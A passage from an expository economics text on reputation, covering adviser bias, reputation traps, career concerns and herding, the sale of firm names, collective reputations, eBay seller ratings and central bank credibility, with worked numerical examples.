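Advice can fail for a similar reason. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If she had given her honest opinion, she would have looked soft on communism.

In Morris's model, an adviser makes two recommendations, and the decision maker learns after each whether it was right. A good adviser wants the same decisions as he does. A biased adviser always wants him to lean the same way, say towards action. Suppose the adviser's information is right three times in four, and she is equally likely to be good or biased. If good advisers tell the truth and biased ones always recommend action, advice against action proves that she is good. Advice in favor of action lowers the chance that she is good from 50 to 20 per cent if it turns out wrong, and to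 43 per cent even if it turns out right.

A good adviser who cares only about good decisions therefore loses influence by truthfully recommending action. If later decisions matter enough to her, she has a reason to advise against action whatever she knows. Morris proves that the first recommendation then carries no information. As good advisers recommend action less often to distinguish themselves from biased ones, recommending it becomes more damaging to an adviser's reputation and less persuasive. Biased advisers then stop recommending it too, so everyone gives the same advice.

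A record can still be worth keeping, because it restrains biased advisers and helps the decision maker learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. If the decision maker cares more about the current decision than the later one, there is an equilibrium in which good advisers tell the truth, and he gains from keeping a record.

Whether honesty harms a good adviser's reputation also depends on the type of bias people suspect. If bad advisers wanted the wrong decision in every case, instead of always the same one, a good adviser could tell the truth without harming her reputation. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular side to improve their reputations, while advisers who want to seem able may repeat what everyone expects.

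### When a lost reputation stays lost

A bad reputation can also outlast its cause, because people who avoid the player don't learn that it has changed. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) studies a firm that earns 1 whenever a customer comes and pays a cost c whenever it makes an effort. Customers want to come only if the firm makes an effort. Some firms always make an effort, some never do, and normal firms choose whether to. A firm's type rarely changes, and customers do not see the change.

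Each customer knows only what became public about the previous period. If that period's customer came, everyone learns whether the firm made an effort. If she stayed away, they learn this only with probability π.

Suppose c = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and π = 0.1. A normal firm with a good record earns 0.4 per period by making an effort. If it shirked, it would earn 1 once and nothing afterwards, an average of only 0.1, so it protects its record. For a normal firm with a bad record, effort costs 0.6 and has a one in ten chance of being noticed. In terms of average payoff, each attempt costs 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.036, so the firm makes no effort and customers are right to stay away. Two identical firms can therefore behave in opposite ways because one had a bad owner long ago.

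In general, a normal firm maintains a good record if c is below δ, but rebuilds a bad one only if c is below δπ/(1 − δ + δπ). The table shows the costs at which it would maintain a good record but not rebuild a bad one.

| Chance that people notice effort when no customer comes | Trap at δ = 0.9 | Trap at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.47 to 0.90 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
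| 50% | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

At δ = 0.9 and π = 0.1, the trap is the only equilibrium for costs between 0.50 and 0.90. Patience and fast-spreading news both make the trap less likely. The firms in Liu and Skrzypacz's model rebuild their reputations, but their customers see recent conduct even when they have little trust in the firm.

Levine also assumes that customers cannot agree on a date for giving every firm a second chance, and that the firm chooses its effort without knowing whether a customer will come. If a normal firm could see a customer arrive before choosing its effort, it would serve her well, because she would make its effort public. She would then have good reason to come, as long as most firms with bad records were normal.

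### Evidence from the laboratory

In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) tested whether people run into the mechanic's difficulty. They varied whether short-lived players could see a long-lived player's past choices, in a setting where a visible record could either help or harm the long-lived player. Reputation seldom did harm, and its benefits were weaker than the theory suggests. Concern for the other player was much stronger than concern for reputation when the two conflicted.

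This makes a complete collapse of trust less likely than the mechanic model implies. The honest mechanic in the model already shares his customer's losses, but real people may mind harming someone even more. If a wrong repair lowered his payoff by 10 instead of 2, the patience cutoff would rise from 3/4 to 11/12.

### Restoring trust

Each of the main remedies removes one of the conditions for a bad reputation. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the losses if they all have long-run objectives. A customer who expects to return can treat a repair as a test. Even after seven engine replacements in a row, there is a 44 per cent chance that the mechanic is honest and would prove it with a tune-up. She loses 0.5 on average today by hiring him, but if he is honest she gains 1 in every later period, so the test is worthwhile if her discount factor δ is above about 0.53.

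The experiments in *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* support this reasoning. In both chain-store and buyer-seller games, long-lived players challenged reputation builders significantly more often than short-lived players did. Patient opponents can weaken a reputation for toughness by testing it, but an honest mechanic needs to be tested to build a reputation for honesty.

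Outside evidence helps most if it shows what the customer needed. If an independent inspector recorded the state of each car, replacing a worn-out engine would not count against a mechanic, because good and bad mechanics would both do it. A bad mechanic would reveal his type the first time he replaced a sound engine. Morris notes that reputational concerns can support honesty in advisers if they can prove afterwards what they knew.

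Ely and colleagues prove that the bad result holds even when customers can see whether the car runs after the repair, as long as the mechanic's diagnosis has some chance of being wrong, however small. A successful engine replacement is then still slightly more likely to come from a bad mechanic. But if one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong, each success raises the odds that he is bad by only 1 per cent. It would take more than 500 successes in a row to drive customers away, instead of eight replacements, and the unravelling argument would need about as many steps. Few mechanics or customers are likely to reason that far ahead.

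Compulsory dealing removes the customer's option to refuse. Suppose an insurer sends every new mechanic ten cars. The chance that all ten need new engines is only 1 in 1,024, so an honest mechanic will almost always get to prove himself by doing a tune-up that a car needs. The drawback is that a bad mechanic also gets ten cars. For a firm in Levine's trap, guaranteed customers would make any new effort visible.

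Anyone judging a record of this kind should also work out how many bad signs an honest player would have produced. If half of all cars need a new engine, a mechanic who has done twenty tune-ups and replaced no engines has almost certainly given some customers the wrong repair.

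## Judging a reputation for ability or quality

The mechanic in the previous section knows whether he is honest, but a newly hired fund manager doesn't yet know how good she is, and neither does anyone else. She and her employers both learn about her ability from her results, so she has a reason to improve those results while her employers are still judging her.

### Working to look able

Economists call this motive a career concern. The standard model comes from Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982. In each period a worker produces

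output = ability + effort + luck,

and employers see only the total. They compete for her, so at the start of each period they pay her the output they expect, which is their estimate of her ability plus the effort they think she will make. Her ability is not a type in the sense used so far, since she has no private knowledge of it, and there is no commitment type to imitate. Her reputation is simply the market's estimate of her ability.

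Suppose the market is initially as unsure of her ability as it is of the luck in a single result. Its starting estimate then counts for as much as one result. After the first period, the market gives that period's output a weight of 1/2, after the second a weight of 1/3, and so on. An extra unit of effort in the first period therefore raises her wage by 1/2 in the second period, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth. At δ = 0.9, all these increases together are worth

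0.9 × 1/2 + 0.9² × 1/3 + 0.9³ × 1/4 + … = 1.56.

The series for the tenth period adds up to only 0.53. It starts with 0.9 × 1/11 because the market has already observed nine results. Holmström's printed formula starts the sum one period too early, which would give 2.56 for the first period. Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* corrects this, since effort cannot affect a wage the employer has already paid.

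| Period | Value to the worker of one more unit of effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.32 |

One unit of effort adds one unit of output, so the efficient level is 1. The worker works too hard for the first three periods and too little from the fourth on. Noisier results weaken the incentive. If luck had four times the variance, the starting estimate would count for as much as four results, and the first-period figure would be 0.90.

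The market can work out how hard she has reason to try, and it subtracts that effort from her output before judging her ability, so her effort doesn't mislead it. But she would be judged less able if she stopped trying. Suppose effort *a* costs her *a*²/2, so that she exerts 1.56 units in the first period. If she made no effort, the market would still subtract 1.56, and would underestimate her ability by 0.78 in the second period and 0.52 in the third. Economists call this signal jamming. She would be better off if she could promise to work less. Her first-period wage includes 1.56 for effort that costs her 1.21, a gain of 0.34, while a binding promise to exert one unit would gain her 0.50.

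An employer who takes a young worker's record at face value will therefore be disappointed later, even if her ability never changes. Some employers seem to make up for the fading incentive with pay. Gibbons and Murphy (1992) found that firms tie chief executives' pay more closely to performance as retirement approaches. However, Kahn and Sherer (1990) found the opposite pattern for bonuses among managers in a single industrial company.

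In Mailath and Samuelson's model of competent and inept firms, competent firms never make an effort, because of the prospect that they will eventually stop, unless firms sometimes change hands. Wolitzky explains that Holmström's worker still makes an effort early on because employers go on paying for ability. Unlike a competent firm that shirks, an able worker who stops trying still produces more than a less able one.

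### When ability changes

With fixed ability, the market eventually knows the worker so well that her effort falls towards zero. If her ability drifts, old results go out of date and the market has to keep watching, much as it does when firms change owners unseen. Let k be the weight that the market gives to the latest result in the long run. The value of one more unit of effort then settles at

δk ÷ (1 − δ(1 − k)).

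The more ability changes from one period to the next, compared with the luck in each result, the larger k becomes.

| Variance of the change in ability, relative to luck | Weight on the latest result, k | Long-run value of effort at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/100 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 1/10 | 27% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.85 |

The value of effort cannot exceed δ in the long run, so an impatient worker always puts in too little effort. A patient worker comes close to the efficient level even if her ability changes slowly. At δ = 0.99, the value in the third row would be 0.96.

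Holmström's model is unusually simple because it assumes that ability and luck are normally distributed. The market's uncertainty about ability therefore depends only on how many results it has seen, so a star and a failure with equally long careers work equally hard. This would not generally hold with other distributions.

### Following others to look able

The worker in this model can only choose how hard to try, but people who pick investments or make forecasts can also influence their reputations through the picks and forecasts they make. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that this can lead them to ignore their own information. Chevalier and Ellison (1999) summarise the mechanism in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*. Smart managers receive related information about an investment, while the others receive unrelated noise, so a manager whose information conflicts with a colleague's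 has reason to doubt her own ability.

For example, suppose two managers each have an even chance of being smart. Two smart managers always see the same sign, good or bad. In any other pair, the signs agree half the time. The first manager acts on what she sees. If observers expect the second to act on what he sees too, agreement raises their belief that he is smart from 50 to 60 per cent, and disagreement lowers it to 33 per cent. If his reputation is all he cares about, he copies her whatever he has seen. Once observers expect copying, they learn nothing about him from his choice, and investors lose the benefit of his information.

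The same can happen to an adviser with nobody to copy. Suppose asset A is the better buy four times in five. A smart adviser always knows which asset is better, and any other adviser guesses. If observers initially give her a 50 per cent chance of being smart and expect her to be honest, recommending A raises that chance to 62 per cent and recommending B lowers it to 29 per cent. She is then tempted to recommend A even when she believes B is better. Her only concern is to avoid seeming incompetent, whereas Morris's advisers avoided certain advice for fear of seeming biased.

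Other models predict the opposite. In Prendergast and Stole (1996), managers know how good their information is, so a young manager makes bold choices to show confidence, while an older one avoids changing course because that would suggest earlier mistakes. Zwiebel (1995) predicts that average managers play safe to avoid dismissal, while the best and the worst may take unconventional risks. An investor therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a young manager will be too timid or too bold.

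### Evidence from fund managers and analysts

Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers of American share funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he left his post and then either disappeared from the industry's database or turned up managing less money. The termination rate was 15.5 per cent a year. For a manager of average age, about 44, trailing the market by ten percentage points raised the probability of termination by about seven points. For a manager ten years younger, it raised the probability by 14 points, as we would expect if employers still had more to learn about him.

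Young managers also had little to gain from standing out. Among those under 45 who trailed the market, each further point of underperformance raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, while among those who beat it, each further point of outperformance lowered the chance by only 0.3. The choice of shares mattered even for managers with the same returns. A 35-year-old whose mix of industries was one standard deviation more unusual than average had a 4.5-point higher risk of termination if he trailed the market and a 2.0-point higher risk if he beat it, though the second estimate could easily be due to chance.

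Managers behaved as these incentives suggest. Managers ten years younger than average held industry mixes about 11 per cent closer to the typical fund's, and took about 7 per cent less of the risk that comes from departing from the market. Dismissals cannot easily explain this, because firing bold young managers should leave a more cautious older group, and the older managers were bolder. But the data cover only a few years, so a difference between generations could look like an effect of age.

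It is less clear that employers were learning about ability. Older managers may be harder to dismiss, or funds may replace managers to please investors. Chevalier and Ellison found some evidence for the second explanation. Replacing the manager of a badly performing fund appeared to roughly halve the outflow of money caused by the poor performance. They point out that a manager worried about his job has the same incentives whatever the reason for the dismissals.

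Stock analysts show a similar pattern. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts with more experience, a better record of accuracy or a larger employer were more likely to be bold. The second finding alone could mean only that beginners sensibly trust their own information less. The dismissals are stronger evidence of a career concern because they show a penalty for boldness beyond the penalty for being wrong.

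The people who decide an analyst's career may not want what investors want. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a high-status brokerage house. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to make such a move. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares that their own house had underwritten. An investor who takes an analyst's rise as proof of good forecasting may therefore be relying on a reputation for optimism.

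### Quality that a firm has to build

In these models, a person's ability is fixed or drifts by itself. A firm can often change the quality of what it sells, but only slowly, by training staff or redesigning a product. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013), in *Reputation for Quality*, study such a firm. Its reputation is the probability customers assign to its product being good rather than bad, and they pay a price equal to that probability. Occasionally a shock makes the product obsolete, and the firm's investment at that moment determines whether the next one is good. Customers see neither the investment nor the quality. Because quality lasts, investing is profitable even if customers expect the firm to stop later.

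How much a firm gains from investing in quality depends on the kind of news customers receive. Suppose first that they learn only from breakthroughs, such as a successful drug trial, which a bad product never produces. A breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to 100 per cent, a gain of 80 points for a firm at 20 per cent but only 10 for a firm at 90. The firm therefore invests when its reputation is below some cutoff and stops when it is above. Without new breakthroughs, its reputation falls until the firm starts investing again. Reputation therefore moves in cycles.

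Now suppose that customers learn only from breakdowns, such as exploding batteries, which a good product never suffers. A breakdown reduces the firm's reputation to zero, so a firm with a reputation of 90 per cent has far more to lose than one at 20 per cent. Firms therefore invest only when their reputation is above some cutoff. A firm that starts above the cutoff either keeps its high reputation or loses it in a breakdown and never recovers. Many cutoffs are possible, because customers who believe that a firm is not investing pay it too little to make investment worthwhile.

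The difference between learning from breakdowns and learning from breakthroughs is starkest for a firm with a perfect reputation. Suppose that products become obsolete once a year on average, that bad ones break down once a year on average, and that the interest rate is 10 per cent. If customers learn from breakdowns and expect the firm to invest, it will do so as long as the cost is below about 83 per cent of its revenue. If they learn from breakthroughs, it will not invest however small the cost, because customers who were sure that it was investing would keep paying the full price without any new success. When products become obsolete so fast that quality depends almost entirely on current effort, firms do not invest if customers learn from breakthroughs, but may still invest if customers learn from breakdowns.

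Most news, such as mixed consumer reports, is less clear-cut and hardly changes the minds of customers who are already nearly certain. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that if investment is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which firms with low and middling reputations invest and those near the top do not. In one of their numerical examples, the firm stops investing once its reputation passes 90 per cent.

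Their prediction that firms with poor reputations keep trying for a breakthrough also does not always hold. In *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022), the firm is unsure of its own quality and can leave the market. After a breakthrough, its investment first rises and then falls as time passes without another, and if none comes, it eventually exits. A once-successful firm that has gone a long time without a breakthrough may therefore be working hard or close to giving up.

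Cabral and Hortaçsu found that an eBay seller who receives negative feedback becomes more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. This fits the breakdown case, in which a firm stops investing once it has lost its good reputation. It could also mean that buyers complain more readily about a seller whom others have already criticised.

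## Following a reputation that belongs to a name or an organisation

A worker's career concern fades as she nears retirement, because she can't pass her reputation on to anyone. A restaurant owner can sell her reputation with the restaurant's name, so she has a reason to keep it good until she leaves.

### Names that outlive their owners

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, used this idea to explain how a firm can keep people's trust even as the people in charge change. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that the firm in Kreps's theory is an intangible name. A succession of people make decisions under that name, and each protects it because they have a stake in its value.

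Kreps uses the payoffs of the purchase game described earlier, in which the firm earns 1 from a sale with high effort and 2 from a sale with low effort. Suppose each owner buys the name from the previous owner at a price p, runs the firm for one period, and can then sell the name to the next owner for p. Customers buy only from a firm whose name has no record of low effort.

An owner who gives high effort earns 1 now and can later resell the name for p, which is worth δp today. An owner who gives low effort earns 2, but the name is then worthless. High effort is at least as good if δp is at least 1. A newcomer will pay p as long as it is no more than 1 + δp. At δ = 0.9, any price between 1.11 and 10 meets both conditions. If the price is 5, an owner makes 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 with high effort and 2 − 5 = −3 with low effort.

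Such a price exists whenever δ is at least 1/2, the same patience a single owner who lived forever would need to give high effort. A series of short-lived owners can therefore act like one long-lived player by trading the name.

The arrangement has the same weaknesses as any reputation that rests only on the threat of punishment. If customers expect every owner to shirk, the name is worth nothing and every owner does shirk. The arrangement also unravels by backward induction if one owner is known to be the last, since she has nobody to sell the name to.

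The next owner, and the customers or workers who deal with the firm, must also be able to tell whether the current owner has kept the firm's promises. This is difficult when something unforeseen happens. Hart, in *Norms and the theory of the firm*, gives the example of a company that promises not to lay workers off unless "things are really bad". Workers and managers may honestly disagree about whether that point has come. Kreps thought that corporate culture helps here, by which he meant a set of principles, known throughout the firm, about "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done". A rule that managers take a pay cut before anyone loses a job may suit some crises badly, but workers can see whether the company has followed it.

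### Why good names attract bad buyers

In Kreps's example, all owners are alike. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, assumes instead that some are better than others and that customers don't see when a firm changes owners. He proves that owners will then buy and sell names, even if the economy ends at a known date.

To see why, take the earlier example in which good sellers succeed nine times in ten, bad ones five times in ten, and the two are equally common. Suppose customers pay a price equal to the chance of success they expect. A firm with a new name can charge 0.70. If nobody traded names, customers would be 95 per cent sure that a firm with five successes in a row was good, and would pay it 0.88. A retiring owner has no more use for such a name, while a newcomer could earn an extra 0.18 with it in the first period alone. Both would gain from a sale, so there can't be an equilibrium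 in which nobody trades names.

Tadelis also proves that good types can't be the only buyers of good names. Customers pay before they see the work, so a bad newcomer would collect the extra 0.18 too. A good newcomer is more likely to keep the name good afterwards, but this advantage is worth little if customers are already almost certain about the owner. The table shows how much one more result would change their belief.

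| Belief that the owner is good | After a success | After a failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 1% | 8 points |
| 50% | 64% | 17% | 48 points |
| 95% | 97% | 79% | 18 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 95% | 4 points |

Good newcomers cannot be the only buyers of the very best names. If they were, customers would be 99 per cent sure that the owner of such a name was good, and the next result would change the firm's reputation by only four points. Under a new name that starts at 50 per cent, a success would raise the reputation to 64, and after a failure the owner could drop the name and start again at 50, a difference of 14 points. A good newcomer therefore has more to gain by proving herself under a new name. A bad newcomer is less likely to succeed, so she values the ready-made reputation more and would outbid the good one.

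Mailath and Samuelson found a related pattern among entrants who compete for the name of a departing firm. Competent entrants are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they hope to build into a good one. Inept entrants buy either low reputations or high ones that they then run down. Judging from the table, this is probably because skill affects a firm's reputation most when customers are unsure about the firm. News of a change in ownership is therefore more worrying if the firm's reputation was excellent than if it was average.

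### Whether customers gain from the trade

In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001), owners who are about to retire work as hard as young ones if they can sell their firms' names. Good work is rewarded because the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, as Tadelis (2001) shows in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*.

Others are less optimistic. Filipovich (2000) studied several economies with a finite number of generations and found that trade in names did not improve the quality that customers received, and could make it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, point to a cost for good firms, which are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire but earn less from their reputations while they are working. Owners who discount the future also value the sale money less because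 it comes last. Trade in names thus helps most where owners near retirement would otherwise let quality slip, but this benefit has to outweigh the harm from making a good record less informative to customers.

In Tadelis's incentive model, announcing every change of ownership can leave society worse off. If customers desert any firm that changes hands, its owner can't sell the name and loses the reason to protect its reputation.

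Hart finds it implausible that a firm's reputation should matter only when customers don't notice a new owner. He asks why a company keeps its reputation for trustworthiness when its chief executive leaves, and thinks that economists have no good answer yet. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) offer a partial one. In their model, customers see that a firm has changed hands and could go elsewhere, but in equilibrium they believe that the new owner is good too, so they stay. Their loyalty lets a good owner sell the firm at a premium.

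### Inheriting a group's bad name

People also carry the reputation of groups they belong to, such as a profession or a civil service. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) explains how newcomers can suffer for what earlier members did. Clients in the model see only part of an individual's record. They could ignore the group if they saw all of it. Members would have no reason to behave well if clients saw none of it. Clients also don't know how long someone has been in the group, so they can't tell a newcomer from a long-standing member whose misconduct was never discovered.

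Suppose that 40 per cent of the officials in a customs service are always honest, 10 per cent always cheat, and the other half are opportunists who do whatever benefits them most. One in ten officials leaves each period, and newcomers arrive in the same proportions. If an official has ever cheated, a client has a 50 per cent chance of finding out. She trusts an official with a clean record only if she thinks the chance of honest treatment is at least 80 per cent. An opportunist gains 10 more per period from being trusted than from being distrusted, and gains 4 from cheating.

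In good times the opportunists are honest, and a clean record means a 94 per cent chance of honest treatment. Suppose an exceptional temptation leads every opportunist to cheat once. Their records can't get worse, so they go on cheating. Even if every opportunist who joined later were honest, a clean record would mean only a 62 per cent chance of honest treatment in the next period. The figure would reach 79 per cent in the seventh period and pass 80 in the eighth.

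With a discount factor of 0.95 and a one in ten chance of leaving each period, new opportunists who would have to wait seven periods to be trusted do better by cheating. They cheat from the start, so the next newcomers face the same suspicion, and trust never returns, even after everyone involved in the original scandal has left.

Tirole shows that a one-period crackdown can't undo the damage. In this example, the crackdown would have to last six periods, until trust was near enough in time that a newcomer would rather stay honest and wait for it. Tirole calls the result an example and doesn't claim that corruption always rises more easily than it falls. He also assumes that clients never forget a misdeed they could find out about, and suggests that if evidence faded, officials who had cheated might become honest again.

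Unlike a society, a company can try to repair its reputation by dismissing people. Car buyers don't know who built their car, so the fear of being fired keeps workers careful. But a company with a bad name gets low prices, which makes its jobs less worth keeping and its workers less careful. If it lost its reputation during a period of lax management, replacing only the workers it catches being careless may never restore it. Tirole concludes that the company's only chance may be to dismiss the whole workforce, including honest workers, if it can afford to.

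### What a seller's name is worth

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured the value of a seller's name in an experiment on the online auction site. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual identity and the other under one of his new identities. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established name, and the difference was 8.1 per cent of the selling price. Since the same person sold similar goods under the old and new names, differences in skill or stock can't explain the gap, though the experiment covered only one dealer and one kind of product.

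A premium of this size protects buyers only against fairly small frauds. If the dealer sold 100,000 dollars' worth of postcards a year and a new identity took two years to catch up, abandoning the old one would cost him at most about 16,000 dollars.

Buyers may also have good reason to pay newcomers less. Cabral shows that when names are easy to change, sellers who have failed start again under new ones. Suppose each seller makes two sales, with the success rates used above, and everyone whose first sale fails takes a new name. The chance that a seller with a new name is good then falls from 50 to 42 per cent, which lowers the prices that honest beginners get too. However, buyers did not seem to study beginners' records closely. In a second experiment, which Resnick and colleagues described in a 2003 draft, one or two negative ratings had no effect on the prices that new identities got.

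A first negative rating matters a great deal for sellers with more to lose. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5 per cent to minus 8 per cent after a seller's first negative rating. Over ten weeks, the earlier rate would increase sales by 63 per cent and the later rate would reduce them by 57 per cent. Subsequent negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster and did much less damage.

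Just before leaving the site, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This would be expected if owners who couldn't sell their names exploited their reputations before leaving, but a run of bad luck could also have driven them out. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) also say that some sellers may return under new identities, and that good sellers have an incentive to collect favorable ratings by buying things before they start to sell. Ratings earned as a buyer show that someone pays promptly, which is weak evidence that they will deliver what they sell.

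### Finding out who stands behind the name

A homeowner choosing a roofing firm for its thirty-year-old name and ten-year guarantee should find out who owns the name and what that person would lose if her roof leaked in year eight. An owner who hopes to sell the firm or leave it to her daughter would lose part of the firm's value. An owner who plans to close it when she retires would lose very little, and so would a salaried manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit. A manager whose pension or shares depend on the firm's later success has more reason to care.

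The homeowner should also check whether the firm has changed hands. If it was sold last year, most of its thirty-year record is evidence about the previous owner, and customers who haven't noticed the sale may still be paying prices based on that owner's work. The older record remains useful if the same roofers work there under the same rules. Otherwise, she should look at the roofs the firm has built since the sale.

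## Judging the credibility of central banks and governments that borrow

People who doubt a central bank's promise of low inflation still have to use its money, so they protect themselves by asking for higher wages and setting higher prices in advance. Their doubts therefore affect wages and prices even if the bank keeps its promise.

### Why a believed promise is worth breaking

Kydland and Prescott described the difficulty in 1977, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether reputation could solve it. In their model, inflation costs society

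(a/2) × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

in each period. The first term is the harm that inflation does. The second is the benefit of a surprise. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed their wages, firms hire more workers. The government's debts also shrink in real terms, by about 10 billion dollars for each percentage point of surprise in the United States of 1981.

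Let a = 1 and b = 10, with inflation in percentage points. A bank that takes expectations as given does best with inflation of b/a, or 10 per cent. People work this out and expect 10 per cent, so the inflation surprises nobody and the cost is 50. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, the cost would be zero. But once people expected zero inflation, inflation of 10 per cent would bring a net benefit of 50, so the bank would want to break its promise.

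What Barro and Gordon call reputation is the threat of punishment, since everyone knows the bank's type. People expect the promised rate as long as the bank delivers it, and expect 10 per cent for one period after a breach. Breaking a promise of zero gains the bank 50 now and costs it 50 next period, which is worth only 45 today at δ = 0.9. Zero is therefore not credible. The lowest rate that is credible is

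(b/a) × (1 − δ) ÷ (1 + δ),

or about 0.5 per cent. If the punishment lasted forever, zero would be credible for any δ of at least 1/2, and nothing in the model determines how long it lasts. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, doubts that millions of wage setters would all settle on the best of these equilibria. A government announcement would hardly help them, because governments have obvious reasons to make false ones.

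### A bank that may be committed

*Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1984) and *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) instead adapt Kreps and Wilson's solution of the chain-store game. In Barro's version, the commitment type always delivers zero inflation. A normal bank has the costs above and a term of known length. The first time it inflates, it reveals its type, and people expect 10 per cent inflation from then on.

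A normal bank that is willing to randomise must be indifferent between inflating this year and waiting until next year. Inflating now gains it 50. If it waits, next year's cost will be 10 × expected inflation − 50, instead of the 50 it would face with its type revealed. The two options are equally good if

δ × (100 − 10 × expected inflation) = 50.

At δ = 0.9, this gives expected inflation of 4.4 per cent. Since the only possible outcomes are zero and 10, people must see a 56 per cent chance of zero. In general that chance is 1/(2δ), and it plays the same part as b in the chain-store game. Each year of zero inflation divides the belief in commitment by 1/(2δ), and a normal bank delivers zero with probability

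(1/(2δ) − belief) ÷ (1 − belief).

The table shows an eight-year term with μ at 10 per cent. Each row applies if inflation has been zero so far.

| Year | Belief that the bank is committed | Chance that a normal bank delivers zero | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 54% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 17% | 46% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 31% | 36% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 56% | 0% | 4.4% |

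Between year 5 and year 8 the bank's reputation rises from 10 to 56 per cent, yet expected inflation doesn't fall. People become more confident that the bank is committed, but they also know that a normal bank is increasingly likely to inflate as its term runs out. Barro found this discouraging for anyone who relies on reputation to bring expectations down.

It also hurts a committed bank. From year 6 on, its inflation is 4.4 points lower than people expected, which causes a loss of 44 a year in jobs and output, almost as much as the loss of 50 a year under a bank that nobody trusts. Backus and Driffill conclude that an attempt to reduce inflation may cause a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible. Rational forecasters will also overpredict inflation year after year, because they have to allow for the occasional year when it is much higher than expected.

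Rogoff has two reservations. The prior μ strongly affects the predictions, and the theory does not explain where the prior comes from. The results for the last years of the table also depend on the governor not caring what happens after the term ends, but a governor who gives in probably damages trust in the next governor too.

Wage earners are also long-lived, and a patient observer may hold back for fear of punishment. Celentani and Pesendorfer (1996), in *Reputation in Dynamic Games*, show that this fear disappears when each observer is too small for anyone to notice what she does. In one example, a government wants households to invest in capital that never wears out. Once they have invested, the government does best to tax the capital heavily, because it has no further investment to lose. If everyone knows the government's type, nobody invests, however patient they all are. If the government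 may be a commitment type, a patient government gets nearly what it could earn by binding itself.

Building a reputation works only if people can recover from their early mistakes. Suppose a government wants a reputation for opening its markets, so that firms will modernise in time. If it opens them before firms believe it will, those that have not modernised go out of business before they can act on what they have learned.

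### Accepting a recession to prove a point

Barro's committed bank does the same thing every year, but a bank that merely dislikes inflation more than most can choose a policy that a softer bank would not copy. Vickers (1986) studied these two types, which he called "dry" and "wet", in *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*.

Suppose a bank is in office for two years and values both equally, and that b is 2 for a dry bank and 6 for a wet one. In the second year each chooses the inflation it prefers, 2 or 6 per cent. If people mistook a wet bank for a dry one, they would expect 2 per cent that year instead of 6, which would raise the bank's payoff by 6 × 4 = 24. To be mistaken for a dry bank, it would have to copy the dry bank's first-year inflation, and choosing a rate of x instead of 6 lowers its payoff by (6 − x)²/2. The dry bank can therefore prove itself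 only by choosing a rate so low that this loss is at least 24, which means letting prices fall by 0.9 per cent.

The dry bank loses 4.3 by doing this and gains 8, so it is willing. If people initially thought the two types equally likely, they expected inflation of about 2.5 per cent, and the lower actual rate causes a recession. Afterwards the dry bank can return to 2 per cent and people will believe it.

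The dry bank needs the recession only because people can't see its aims. Salsano (2005), in *Monetary Policy in the Presence of Imperfect Observability*, adds a group who know the bank's aims from the start. If half the public knew, a wet bank would gain only 12 by pretending to be dry, and the dry bank could prove itself with inflation of 1.1 per cent. If two-thirds knew, the dry bank could choose the 2 per cent it prefers. A published mandate that people understand may therefore save jobs, if it reveals what the bank will do.

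### American inflation since the 1960s

Errors in forecasts of American inflation follow the pattern that these models predict. *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation* (King and Lu, 2021) reports that professional forecasters mostly underpredicted inflation before 1980 and overpredicted it afterwards. King and Lu take this as a sign that policymakers before 1980 could not commit, while those after 1980 could but were not believed.

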